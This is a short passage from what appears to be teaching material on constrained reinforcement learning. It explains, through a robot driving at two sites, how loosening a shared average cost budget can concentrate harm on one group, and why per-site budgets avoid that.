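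The minimum-cost run described earlier gives an estimate of the lowest achievable cost. If the budget is below that minimum, the designer has to decide whether the minimum is tolerable. If the budget is above it, relaxing the budget is optional, and the designer has to justify the extra harm by the true reward it brings.

An expected cost adds up harm across everyone the agent affects, so loosening a budget can put all the extra harm on one group. Suppose the three-speed robot works equally often at two sites under a shared average budget of 2, and drives at medium speed at both. Fast driving earns 8 at the first site and 9 at the second. If the designer raises the budget to 3, the robot drives fast only at the second site, where the cost doubles from 2 to 4, while the first site's cost stays at 2. The people at the second site may get none of the reward. A separate budget for each site prevents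 this, and the designer can then ask the people at each site before loosening theirs.
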